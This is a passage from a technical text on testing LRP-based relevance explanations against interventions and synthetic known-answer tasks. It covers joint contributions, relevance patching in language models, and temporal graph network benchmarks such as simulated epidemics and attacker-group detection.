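A small change in the input scores can be correct. Suppose a temporal graph network passes a person's final memory straight to the decoder. Randomising the decoder redistributes relevance among the numbers in that memory, but if the same few meetings shaped all of them, those meetings should still rank highest. To test whether the small change is correct, the builder can explain two different outputs of the trained model with the same lower factor. If the explanations agree, but removing inputs shows that the outputs depend on different meetings, the propagation rule is at fault.

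## Testing against interventions inside the network

Randomising weights shows whether an explanation depends on a module, but not whether it describes the module correctly. Testing this requires changing something inside the trained network and comparing the result with what the relevance scores predict. Joint relevance needs a special version of this test because it covers only the part of the output that runs through chosen neurons in several layers at once.

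### The joint contribution

Xiong and colleagues test joint relevance against an intervention-based quantity called the joint contribution. Suppose A and B are sets of neurons in two different layers, and f is the network's output. Removing A lowers the output by f − f(without A), which covers everything that runs through A. Removing B does the same for B. The sum of the two drops counts whatever runs through both sets twice, while the drop from removing A and B together counts it once. Subtracting the third drop from the sum leaves the overlap:

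C(A, B) = f − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without A and B).

With three layers, the formula needs eight outputs. It takes the output with nothing removed, subtracts the three outputs with one set removed, adds the three with two sets removed, and subtracts the one with all three removed. Each further layer doubles the number of runs.

We can try this on the cancelling network (g₁ = h₁ + h₂, g₂ = h₁, y = g₁ − g₂) at h = (1, 1), where y = 1. Setting h₁ to zero leaves y at 1, setting g₁ to zero gives −1, and setting both to zero gives 0. The joint contribution of h₁ and g₁ is therefore 1 − 1 − (−1) + 0 = 1, the same as their joint relevance under LRP-0. The other pairs work the same way:

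| Pair | Joint contribution | LRP-0 | Gamma, γ = 1 | Z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and g₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| h₂ and g₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| h₁ and g₂ | −1 | −1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| h₂ and g₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interventions can distinguish the three rules, but checking the totals can't, because all three conserve relevance. Removing h₁ alone would reveal less, because its effects through the two routes cancel and the output doesn't change.

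The joint contribution can also help test how to treat the bias. In the saturating network (a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = a − b) at x = (1, 1), y is 1. It stays at 1 without x₁, rises to 2 without b, and is 1 without both, so the joint contribution of x₁ and b is 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 = −1. LRP-0 with the bias kept matches this value, while the normalised version without the bias gives −0.5. Shapley values for the inputs favoured leaving the bias out at this point. The two tests differ because Shapley values divide the output between the inputs, while the joint contribution concerns only the route from x₁ through b.

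LRP-0 matches in these cases, and does so in general as long as no ReLU switches on or off. The output is then a sum with one term for each walk, including walks that start at a bias. Removing neurons deletes the walks through them, so the formula leaves exactly the terms for walks that pass through both sets. LRP-0 with a visible bias adds up the same terms.

The match fails when a removal switches a ReLU. At x = (0.6, 0.6) in the saturating network, b is 0.2, and removing x₁ turns b off. The joint contribution of x₁ and b is then −0.2. LRP-0 with the bias gives −0.6, and the normalised version gives −0.1, which is closer.

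The joint contribution is also an imperfect standard. Suppose y = min(p + q, 1), where p copies a lower neuron u, q copies a lower neuron v, and all four equal 1. No walk runs through both u and q, so their joint relevance should be 0. But y is 1 if either u or q is removed and 0 if both are, so their joint contribution is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. This nonzero value comes from the saturation at y, above both neurons. Even a perfect account of the walks can therefore differ from the joint contribution, and the gap probably grows with the number of nonlinear layers above the chosen neurons.

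### Results on MNIST and VGG-16

Xiong and colleagues ran the test on two networks. The first is the handwritten-digit classifier described earlier, trained on MNIST to 97.71 per cent accuracy. On this network they used LRP-0 and scored pairs of neurons, one from each hidden layer, and then triples that also included an input pixel. The second is VGG-16, where they scored pairs of channels and pairs of clusters on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images. To form the clusters, they treated the activations at each position in a layer as one vector and sorted these vectors into eight clusters. Pairing the clusters at the end of block 1 with those at the end of block 5 gives only 64 pairs per image.

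They compared joint relevance with three baselines. The first adds up the LRP relevance of each set, computed separately. The second, occlusion, measures the drop in output when all the sets are removed together. The third adds up the neurons' activations. The table gives the correlation of each score with the joint contribution, averaged over the whole MNIST test set or the 100 ImageNet images.

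| Score | MNIST pairs | MNIST triples | VGG-16 channels | VGG-16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of separate LRP scores | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.332 |
| Occlusion | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Activation | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.162 |

Joint relevance ranks first in every column, but its 0.947 on MNIST pairs is weak evidence for the method because the two quantities being compared are nearly equal by construction. The network's output is a weighted sum of the 128 neurons in the upper hidden layer. The joint contribution of a lower neuron i and an upper neuron j therefore reduces to j's output weight times the change in j when i is removed. If removal means setting i to zero and j stays active, that change is i's activation times its weight to j, which is the number LRP-0 starts from. The two can differ only if removing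 i switches j on or off, or because normalising without the bias rescales j's column. The result confirms that these differences are small in a trained network, but it doesn't show that joint relevance works where the two quantities aren't nearly equal by construction.

The triples are a harder test because they cross a second layer of ReLUs. A correlation of 0.447 means that a straight-line fit to joint relevance accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation in joint contribution. The corresponding figures are 28 per cent for channels and 16 per cent for clusters. Relevance scores of this quality are useful for choosing what to examine next, but a single score poorly predicts what an intervention will do.

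The VGG-16 experiment also used different rules, with z-plus in the convolutional layers. Z-plus can't give a negative share, while the joint contribution can be negative, as for h₁ and g₂ above. The experiments changed the network and the rules together, so they can't show how much of the lower correlation comes from each. Running LRP-0 and gamma on the same VGG-16 pairs would help separate the effect of the rules from that of the network.

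The baselines were easy to beat because they were not designed to predict interactions. If neuron i is inactive, setting it to zero changes nothing, so its joint contribution with any neuron j is zero. Summing the separate LRP scores still gives that pair all of j's relevance, and this error occurs very often in a layer with many inactive neurons. Occlusion is a poor predictor for a different reason: it covers everything that runs through either set instead of only what runs through both.

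A fairer baseline would be the product of the two neurons' separate relevances. The product is zero whenever either neuron has no relevance, and it equals the joint relevance when the shares between the two layers have collapsed (see the previous section). If joint relevance beat the product, the tables of shares would have to contain information about which neurons work together. Xiong and colleagues didn't include this comparison.

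The result for clusters is the weakest of the four. Joint relevance leads occlusion by 0.055 and the sum of LRP scores by 0.066, but the averages have no confidence intervals. An image-by-image comparison would show whether the lead is consistent. A somewhat smaller lead is expected because a cluster contains many neurons and is rarely inactive as a whole, which removes the first-order baselines' main disadvantage. But these pairs also span the 11 convolutional layers over which z-plus shares are most likely to collapse.

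Xiong and colleagues also ranked the sets by each score and added up the joint contributions of the top k. They show these sums only as curves, without reporting the numbers. Joint relevance does better than the baselines on both networks, and the MNIST plots also include a random ranking. A method does well on this measure if it finds the large positive contributions, even if it makes errors further down the list. In the cancelling network, z-plus would get a perfect top-two sum of 2, although it misses the negative route entirely. Its correlation with the joint contribution would also be high, at about 0.90, so a method can score well on both measures while missing evidence against a prediction.

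### What to put in place of a removed neuron

A network needs a value for every neuron, so "removing" a neuron means giving it another value. Xiong and colleagues don't state which value they used, although the joint contribution depends on it.

Three replacement values for a neuron are common, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses all of them in different tests. The simplest is zero. Using the neuron's mean over a dataset instead makes the test measure only what is particular to this input. A counterfactual value comes from running the model on a slightly different input, such as the same sentence with a singular subject in place of a plural one.

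Suppose h₁ in the cancelling network averages 1 over the dataset. At h = (1, 1), replacing h₁ with its mean changes nothing, so its joint contributions with g₁ and g₂ become zero instead of 1 and −1. The LRP-0 scores would then look wrong, although they were exactly right for replacement by zero. Ordinary LRP scores use the whole activation, so replacement by zero is the natural comparison. To predict the effect of a different replacement, a method has to use the difference between the old and new values.

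Setting activations to zero may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, a risk that Arora and colleagues note. The risk is probably greater for large sets. Removing a cluster from block 1 of VGG-16 sets every channel to zero over part of the image, and the change in output may partly reflect how the later layers handle such an unusual input. The definition of faithfulness quoted in the first section requires that the model was trained with the same kind of intervention. Dropout, which sets random neurons to zero during training, nearly meets that requirement, but VGG-16 uses it only in its dense layers.

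Removal tests can mislead when evidence is redundant, whatever replaces the removed part. In June 2026, Xiong and colleagues trained a temporal graph network to detect whether a simulated social network contains a group of attackers, a small cluster of accounts that link up unusually fast. When there are two such groups, removing one should leave the prediction unchanged, and they suggest that this is why occlusion missed the groups in their examples. Their relevance scores marked both groups. A removal test would count those scores as wrong, even though the model could have used either group.

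The result of an intervention depends on its direction. If either of two groups is enough for the prediction, removing one from the full input changes nothing, but adding one to an input that has neither changes the prediction completely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the second direction, putting activations from the intact input into a run on the altered one. Removal tests whether a group is necessary, while addition tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests give opposite answers when evidence is redundant, so a builder should run both.

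The test is also worth repeating with a second replacement value. If the ranking of propagation rules changes, the first ranking depended partly on the replacement value. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* similarly found that gene scores depended strongly on the baseline and the null model.

### Relevance patching in language models

Researchers have many similar tests for language models. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measure the change in the output. This needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's change in activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

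The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, which is often false. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the usual failure, in which the output is locally flat, so the gradient is near zero and the estimate is too small even if the full replacement has a large effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant quadratic term, which one extra calculation can correct, and a smaller cubic remainder.

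Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from LRP, the component's relevance divided by its activation. Multiplying this coefficient by the change in activation gives the predicted effect of the patch. RelP can therefore handle replacing an activation with a counterfactual value, whereas ordinary LRP corresponds to replacing it with zero. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

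They tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a drink to", where the model should answer "John". The second prompt in each pair swaps the two people's roles. The output is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. Across eight models, they compared each method's predictions with the true effects of activation patching on three kinds of component: the attention outputs, the outputs of the MLPs (the ordinary layers between attention steps), and the residual stream (the running sum of all earlier outputs). The table shows the correlations for four of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

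| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

RelP did better in all of the 24 comparisons except one, attention outputs in GPT-2 small. This is strong evidence that LRP coefficients can predict the effects of interventions better than plain gradients do. But the correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested, and all eight are small by current standards.

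Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 in the linear layers, where it is the same as the gradient, and no special rule for attention. The improvement therefore came from treating the divisor in layer normalisation and the nonlinear part of each activation function as constants, and from splitting relevance equally at gates in the models that have them. The experiment isn't evidence for the gamma or z-plus rules. The researchers also scored components one at a time, so the experiment doesn't test joint relevance.

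Later comparisons are favourable but less dramatic. On Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced the activations of the others with their means, and measured how much of the model's behaviour remained. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely. Integrated gradients needed more neurons, and ten backward passes compared with one for RelP.

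On a public benchmark that scores larger components, RelP and plain attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking, although the same team describes RelP as the best method. RelP had a lower error on one set of science questions (0.15 against 0.18) and a higher error on another (0.15 against 0.11). The replacement value made more difference than the choice between the two methods, since attribution patching had an error of 0.15 when it used means instead of counterfactual values.

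Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, compared AttnLRP with a broader set of methods. Its ranking of components was close to the rankings from direct interventions and from the strongest other methods. The weaker gradient methods mostly agreed with these rankings on attention heads but not on MLP blocks, where RelP had improved most on attribution patching. Their own method learns a ranking by training on interventions. At each step it keeps a random number of components, replaces the rest with counterfactual values, and adjusts the components' scores to preserve the output. It scored 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, where higher is better, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

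There is a strong case for training on interventions if the only aim is to find which components matter. But Arora and colleagues learn a ranking, not shares that add up, so their scores can't serve as a module factor. They also point out that a complete causal account of n components would take 2ⁿ runs, because the components' effects may not combine linearly. A decomposition into factors is still attractive as a way to predict, with little compute, the effects of combinations there isn't time to test.

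*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses relevance to shortlist neurons for interventions. In the language model Pythia-1B, RelP and integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both lists. This agreement is not a causal test, since both methods could make the same mistake, and the paper treats it only as a check on the candidates.

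Such a shortcut is more reliable in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between them was 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect when the instruction's direction words changed, but the true effect was negative. A builder who wants to rely on a relevance rule should therefore run some real interventions on that model.

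### Testing one module factor alone

If the scores for a whole network fail an intervention test, the failure doesn't show which module is responsible. A modular decomposition makes it possible to find out, because holding a module's inputs fixed isolates it from the rest of the network:

1. Run the whole network once and store the values at the module's inputs and outputs.
2. Replace one input, or a group of inputs, and keep the others at their stored values.
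3. Rerun only this module and record how much each output changes.
4. Divide each change by the output's original value and compare the result with the share in the module factor.

In the earlier two-module network, the lower module computes h₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + 3x₂, which both equal 4 at x = (1, 1). Setting x₁ to zero lowers h₁ by 3, or 0.75 of its value, and h₂ by 1, or 0.25. These fractions match x₁'s shares in the factor, and the test would fail if the two shares were swapped. The upper module computes y = 2h₁ + 3h₂ = 20. Setting h₁ to zero at the boundary between the modules lowers y by 8, or 0.4 of its value, which matches h₁'s share.

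A module with thousands of outputs needs a summary, which the builder can compute by weighting each output's fractional change by the relevance that output receives from above and adding the results. For x₁ this gives 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45, which equals x₁'s relevance for the whole network and doesn't require running the upper module again. Outputs close to zero need care because dividing by them can produce very large fractions.

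If the factor ignores the bias, the denominator in step 4 has to change to the drop in output from removing all the inputs together, because each share is correct only as a fraction of what the inputs contribute together. For example, the only input to the neuron ReLU(0.01x + 5) gets a share of 1, but removing it at x = 1 lowers the output by only 0.2 per cent. Reporting the drop from removing all the inputs alongside the factor shows how much of the output they account for.

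The test is most informative at gates. The LSTM cell from the section on gates has a forget gate of 0.9, an old memory of 2, an input gate of 0.8 and a candidate of 0.25, so its new memory is 2. The current input sets the gates, and the old hidden state sets the candidate. If both gates would be 0.5 without the current input, the new memory would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.125, a drop of 44 per cent.

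| Input to the cell | Effect of removal on new memory | LRP-all | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old memory | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Old hidden state | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Current input | 0.44 | 0 | 0.5 |

LRP-all matches the first two effects but misses the third, while the equal split is close on the third but gives only half of each of the other two. The effects add up to 1.44, so no set of shares that sum to one could match them all. A builder can still use the test to choose between the rules. LRP-all is better here for tracing what the cell stored, but not for showing which inputs controlled the cell, because it leaves out the most important one.

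Replacement values are easier to choose at a boundary between modules than in the middle of a layer. For the memory update in a temporal graph network, the builder can replace one person's memory with another's, or switch a meeting's mask feature from yes to no. The module has processed each of these values before, although the combination may be new. Replacing several inputs at once is a stricter test than replacing them one at a time, because shares that predict each small change can still fail to predict a large one.

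Even if each module's split passes these tests separately, the combined split may not be faithful. In the capped network from an earlier section, x₁ supplies 2 of the 3 units in h, and y equals h up to a maximum of 1. Removing x₁ lowers h by two thirds, and removing h lowers y to zero, so both factors pass. But removing x₁ from the whole network leaves y unchanged at 1.

Computing the joint contribution across the boundary reveals this. For x₁ and h in the capped network, it is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, while their joint relevance is 0.67. For x₁ and h₁ in the two-module network, it is 20 − 11 − 12 + 9 = 6, or 0.30 of the output, which matches their joint relevance. When each factor passes alone but the pair fails, changing the propagation rule inside either module won't help. The builder has to merge the two modules and define their shares together, or report that the product of their shares doesn't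 predict the effect of removals for that input.

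## Testing against tasks with known answers

The result of an intervention test depends on what replaces the removed neurons or inputs. Synthetic tasks offer a different check, because researchers generate the data and know which parts of each input determine the correct label. They can then see whether an explanation ranks those parts first. In June 2026, Xiong and colleagues built two such tasks for the temporal graph network, a simulated epidemic and a simulated social network containing attackers. They also used a dataset of real political events, which has no known answer.

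### What the known answer describes

Real data rarely come with a correct explanation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird species that appears only in front of certain backgrounds, such as trees. A classifier may then recognise the trees instead of the bird, in which case an explanation that marks only the bird would be wrong. The paper avoids this problem by placing geometric shapes on busy backgrounds unrelated to the class. It still has to assume that the trained model uses the shapes.

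The main weakness of synthetic tasks is the assumption that the model uses the features that determine the label. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish those features from the ones that influence the model's prediction. A faithful explanation has to reflect what the model relies on, including any spurious cue, but a simulation only specifies what determines the label. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns that a trained graph network may capture only one of several valid reasons for a label, or an entirely different one. A faithful explanation of such a network would fail the test because it wouldn't match the known answer.

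*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models, because synthetic data alone doesn't ensure that the known answer describes the model's reasoning. For trained models, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol from text classification. The researcher plants a shortcut, such as a word that always appears with one label, and verifies that the trained model uses it before checking whether the explanation ranks it near the top.

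Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead derive the answer from the model. They generate the same synthetic input without one component and take the drop in the model's output as that component's importance. This avoids the artefacts that come from erasing part of a photograph. But it still removes only one component at a time, so it can underestimate the importance of redundant components.

### Scoring an event

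To compare explanations with known answers about meetings, Xiong and colleagues needed a relevance score for each event. Because an event can affect the prediction both through its messages and through the embedding module, there are four possible scores:

- The feature score adds up the walks that end at the event's features, whichever module they came through.
- The message score adds up the walks that pass through either of the event's two messages, wherever they end.
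- The embedding score counts only the relevance that the event's features receive in the embedding module.
- The full score, which they call event relevance, is the message score plus the embedding score.

Suppose an event's messages hold 0.50 of the output's relevance. Of this, 0.10 goes to the event's features and 0.40 to the two people's old memories. The embedding module sends another 0.05 directly to the features. The feature score is 0.15, the message score 0.50, the embedding score 0.05 and the full score 0.55.

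One figure caption in the paper describes the full score as the sum of the feature and message scores, which would give 0.65 here because it counts the 0.10 twice. The formula in the text avoids this by measuring everything in the layer that holds the event's messages, where each walk passes through only one neuron.

These scores rank events but don't divide the output among them. If all the relevance runs through three successive meetings, each meeting has a message score of 1 and the scores add up to 3.

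The message score can also credit an event with information it didn't bring. In all three experiments, the message is the two old memories and the event's features joined together. Therefore, part of the relevance that passes through a message to Ann goes back to Ann's own earlier memory, which she would have had without the meeting.

### The results

Xiong and colleagues used the gamma rule with γ = 0.1 for linear layers and LRP-all at gates and attention. They compared their scores with those from gradient times input, applied to either the event features or the messages, and from occlusion, which removes one event at a time. They also tested TGNNExplainer, an earlier method that searches for a small set of events that accounts for the prediction. The table gives averages over the top-k events for different values of k. Higher is better in every column.

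| Method | Epidemic, chain recall | Attackers, precision | Politics, pruning | Politics, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.844 | 0.874 | 0.098 | 0.173 |
| Message score | 0.844 | 0.874 | 0.065 | 0.180 |
| Feature score | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.092 | 0.170 |
| Embedding score | 0.104 | – | 0.090 | 0.174 |
| Gradient times input, messages | 0.183 | 0.180 | 0.023 | 0.183 |
| Gradient times input, features | 0.125 | 0.290 | 0.003 | 0.198 |
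| Occlusion | 0.352 | 0.714 | – | – |
| TGNNExplainer | 0.055 | 0.237 | −0.021 | 0.077 |

### Infection chains

The epidemic starts with five of the 500 people infected and has 20 meetings per time step. Xiong and colleagues simulated the spread 1,000 times and treated all infection chains with a probability above 5 per cent as the known answers. They trained the network on 80 graphs and tested it on 20. It predicted whether a person was infected with 81.6 per cent accuracy, close to the highest possible accuracy of about 84 per cent.

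Chain recall is 1 if the k highest-scoring events include at least one complete chain, and 0 otherwise. It gives no credit for finding two of a chain's three events and no penalty for listing irrelevant ones. A list of one or two events can't contain a three-event chain, so if k ran from 1 to 20, even a perfect ranking would average only 0.9 for such a chain, which makes a score of 0.844 very good.

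The embedding score uses the same propagation rules but ignores the event processing module, and its recall is only 0.104. This is strong evidence that an explanation of this network has to include the memory updates. The task suited this test because infection travels through a series of meetings that the network records in memory. A version of the network whose embedding module only copies the memories was almost as accurate, at 80.7 per cent.

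Covering every module isn't enough for high recall. Gradient times input on the messages uses the same neurons as the message score and also passes through the whole network, but its recall is only 0.183. The propagation rule therefore matters about as much here as the choice of what to include. Moving from features to messages raised recall from 0.563 to 0.844 with the LRP rules, but only from 0.125 to 0.183 with gradients.

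We can't tell from this comparison which part of the rule matters. Gradient times input differs from LRP-0 here because the memory update is a GRU, with sigmoid gates and a tanh. Gradients pass through the gates, which LRP-all ignores, and shrink when the tanh is close to its limits. For example, a tanh with an input of 2 outputs 0.96, but gradient times input assigns that input only 0.14. If this happened in three successive updates, only about 0.3 per cent of the relevance would be left. Running the message score with γ = 0, and again with an equal split at the gates, would help separate these effects.

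The original TGNNExplainer ignores the memory updates. Xiong and colleagues adapted it to include them, but this version also failed, with recall falling from 0.055 to 0.021. The original still did poorly when they tried different starting sets of events.

### Could the contact records give the same answer?

A high score can also come from the structure of the data. *GraphFramEx*, an evaluation framework for graph explanations, found that personalized PageRank did best on widely used synthetic benchmarks. PageRank ranks nodes by how easily a random walk reaches them, without using the trained model. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* reports that trivial baselines, such as choosing nodes or edges at random, can recover the known answers of some benchmarks.

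The same could be partly true of the epidemic. Messages travel only between people who meet, so relevance can reach only meetings from which information could have travelled to the target person. Every possible infection chain consists of such meetings. A simple backward search through the contact records might therefore find many of the chains without the model.

Gradient times input has the same structural advantage and still does badly, so structure alone doesn't guarantee a good score. But the experiment has no baseline that uses only the contact records, and no control with random weights. If the full score still found the chains in a network with random weights, its recall would be weak evidence of what the trained network had learned.

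The model's accuracy also doesn't show whether it uses the chains it is supposed to use. A network could predict better than chance just by counting a person's meetings, since people with more meetings are more likely to be infected. For the epidemic, Xiong and colleagues report chain recall but not how removing the chain changes the prediction. Measuring that change with the protocol that Sarpong and Commey describe would show whether the network uses the chain.

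### Chains that single events miss

In the earlier example, joint relevance recovered the chain to person 199 even though one of its three meetings had negative relevance by itself. In a second example, the true chain to person 303 consisted of two meetings, at steps 71 and 81. The second meeting had negative relevance by itself, but the pair ranked first.

In the first example, the second-ranked set of meetings links person 482 to 33, 33 to 70, and 70 to 199, at steps 15, 40 and 60. The third-ranked set links person 1 to 482 at step 5, then repeats the first two of those links. Together they form another route from person 1 to person 199, with four meetings. A search for sets of three meetings can find only parts of this route, so the user has to guess the length of the chain or try several lengths.

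Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since eighty time steps contain 1,600 meetings and about 681 million sets of three. Most sets can be ruled out because no information could pass through all three meetings, but finding the rest still requires a method. These two examples show that joint relevance can recover a chain that single scores miss, but not how often it does, and Xiong and colleagues do not report its average chain recall.

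### Groups of attackers

In the social network task, each graph is a random network with extra groups attached. An attacker group is a "house", a pattern of six connections, completed within seven time steps. Houses that take longer and groups connected in a ring are harmless. The neural network classifies each graph by whether it contains at least one attacker group, and it was right 99.0 per cent of the time. Xiong and colleagues tested the explanations on 450 graphs, half with one attacker group and half with several.

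This task gives better evidence that the known answer describes the model, because it also includes removal tests. Pruning measures how far the predicted probability falls when the top events are removed, and activation measures the probability when only those events remain. The full score reached 0.843 on pruning and 0.565 on activation, compared with 0.698 and 0.443 for occlusion. The events it ranked highest usually belonged to an attacker group, and they also affected the prediction.

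The feature score did equally well on pruning, at 0.845, but scored only 0.206 on activation. This makes sense if the model has learned the intended pattern, because removing any one of a house's six connections breaks it, while keeping it intact requires all six. An explanation can therefore score well on pruning even if it finds only part of the group. The full score's average recall was 0.535, but recall is limited for short lists, since a list of three events can contain at most half of a six-event group.

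Occlusion, with an overall precision of 0.714, did about as well as the full score on graphs with one attacker group but often failed on graphs with several, where the groups are redundant. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes the same problem, citing *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* by Faber and colleagues (2021), which included infection and saturation among its benchmarks for graph networks.

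A fairer competitor would remove events in combination. Shapley values, for instance, would give each of two redundant groups half the credit. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) estimates these values for events by sampling combinations and replacing the missing events with average ones. It reports results comparable to or better than those of TGNNExplainer and another method, TempME. Xiong and colleagues didn't test Shapley values, and left TempME out because of known problems with reproducing results from its code.

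### Political events

The third dataset, ICEWS18, records events between political actors from January to October 2018. Given two actors, the network predicts which of 256 types of event will happen between them, and is right about 33 per cent of the time. Xiong and colleagues ran the pruning and activation tests on 50 correct predictions, using up to 20 of the highest-scoring events.

Removing the events chosen by the full score lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.098, compared with 0.003 for gradient times input. But gradient times input did better when only the chosen events remained, with an average of 0.198 compared with 0.173 for the full score. The full score was much better at finding events the prediction depended on, but slightly worse at finding events that could support it alone. The averages have no confidence intervals, so the small difference in the second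 test may not be meaningful.

The event processing module matters much less here than in the epidemic. The embedding score excludes it but still reaches 0.090 on pruning, close to the full score's 0.098, while the message score reaches only 0.065. Covering every module therefore helps only slightly here, if at all.

The paper's description of this model also conflicts with its scores. According to the appendix, the embedding module only copies the memories. If so, event features couldn't receive relevance there and the embedding score would be zero, as it would be for the attackers, whose embedding score the paper omits. Either the description or the scores must refer to a different model.

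Xiong and colleagues also show explanations of individual predictions. One concerns a United Nations appeal to the Polish legislature on 22 March 2018, which they connect to a bill restricting abortion. The highest-scoring events include the European Commission accusing the legislature and Polish citizens demonstrating against it. These events seem relevant to a human reader, but they chose predictions that would be easy to interpret using news articles, so the examples mainly show that the explanations are plausible. The Polish prediction also falls within the training period, the first 80 per cent of the days.

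Four of the ten highest-scoring events in this example happened 80 days earlier, on 1 January, the first day in the dataset. Xiong and colleagues see such old events as evidence that their method finds long-term influences. But these events might also score highly because, if every memory starts at zero, any relevance that later events don't absorb has to end at the first events that wrote to those memories. Removing only the first day's events would show whether the prediction depends on them.

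### When the extra computation is worthwhile

On the political dataset, the full score takes 20 minutes per explanation, gradient times input takes about 5 minutes, and TGNNExplainer takes 10 seconds. TGNNExplainer is fast because it starts from only 25 events, and the 10 seconds exclude the time needed to train part of the method. The full score's better pruning result probably justifies the extra time, since removing every event in turn would take months.

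The case is weaker for small graphs, where occlusion is faster than the full score and about as accurate if there is only one attacker group. If there are two groups, we could remove events in pairs, since taking one connection from each house would break both. A graph of 50 events has 1,225 pairs, and testing them all would take about 25 seconds at occlusion's speed. That is practical, and it measures the model's behaviour directly.

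### What remains untested

None of these experiments checks whether each module's factor is correct by itself. Errors in two modules could partly cancel, or a rule could divide relevance badly among the numbers in a memory and still rank the right meetings first. A handcrafted network in the style of *XAI-Units* would make the correct factors known. For example, let a person's memory be 1 if they are infected and 0 if not, and let every meeting with an infected person transmit the disease:

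new memory = own memory + (1 − own memory) · other person's memory.

If a healthy person meets an infected one, the new memory is 0 + 1 · 1 = 1, and all its relevance should go to the other person's memory. If both are already infected, the new memory is 1 + 0 · 1 = 1, and all its relevance should go to the person's own earlier memory. LRP-all produces both of these answers if it treats the bracket as a gate. An equal split assigns half the relevance to the bracket in the first case, so this test could distinguish the two rules on a single module.

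Xiong and colleagues also tested only one way of dividing the temporal graph network. Another division could give different results if it set a large module's shares directly. The networks were small, with at most 100 numbers in each memory. Neither the June paper nor the May paper by Xiong and colleagues applies the method to a large language model. The language-model studies described earlier tested LRP rules, but not module factors or the joint relevance of events.

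### Independent work

No other research group appears to have published a replication of the Normalized Relevance Measure or its modular extension, or used either in its own work. Replicating the June results would be difficult for now, because the code is not due to be released until the paper is published.

The closest independent work is *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also traces relevance back through the embedding module and the memory updates. It passes relevance down using matrices whose columns sum to one, so the arithmetic is the same as multiplying module factors. It also uses LRP-all in the GRU, but splits relevance equally between attention weights and values.

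Liu and colleagues tested their method, MemExplainer, on nine real datasets, including Wikipedia edits, emails and human movements in videos. They kept only the events that an explanation selected and measured how much the prediction changed. On every dataset, MemExplainer did better than four earlier methods, including TGNNExplainer and TempME, which hold the memories fixed. This supports the conclusion from the epidemic test that explanations should cover the memory updates.

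Tracing relevance further back didn't always help. On two datasets the results improved with depth and then got worse, and on two others they were better at shallow depths. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer history makes the important events harder to identify.

MemExplainer's score for an event is also closer to the feature score than to the full score, because it adds up the relevance that reaches the event's own features and timing. The event scores therefore sum to the model's output, which overlapping message scores can't do. In the epidemic task, though, the feature score had a chain recall of only 0.563, against 0.844 for the message score. MemExplainer hasn't been tested on that task, and its results on real data provide no independent evidence for message scores or joint relevance.
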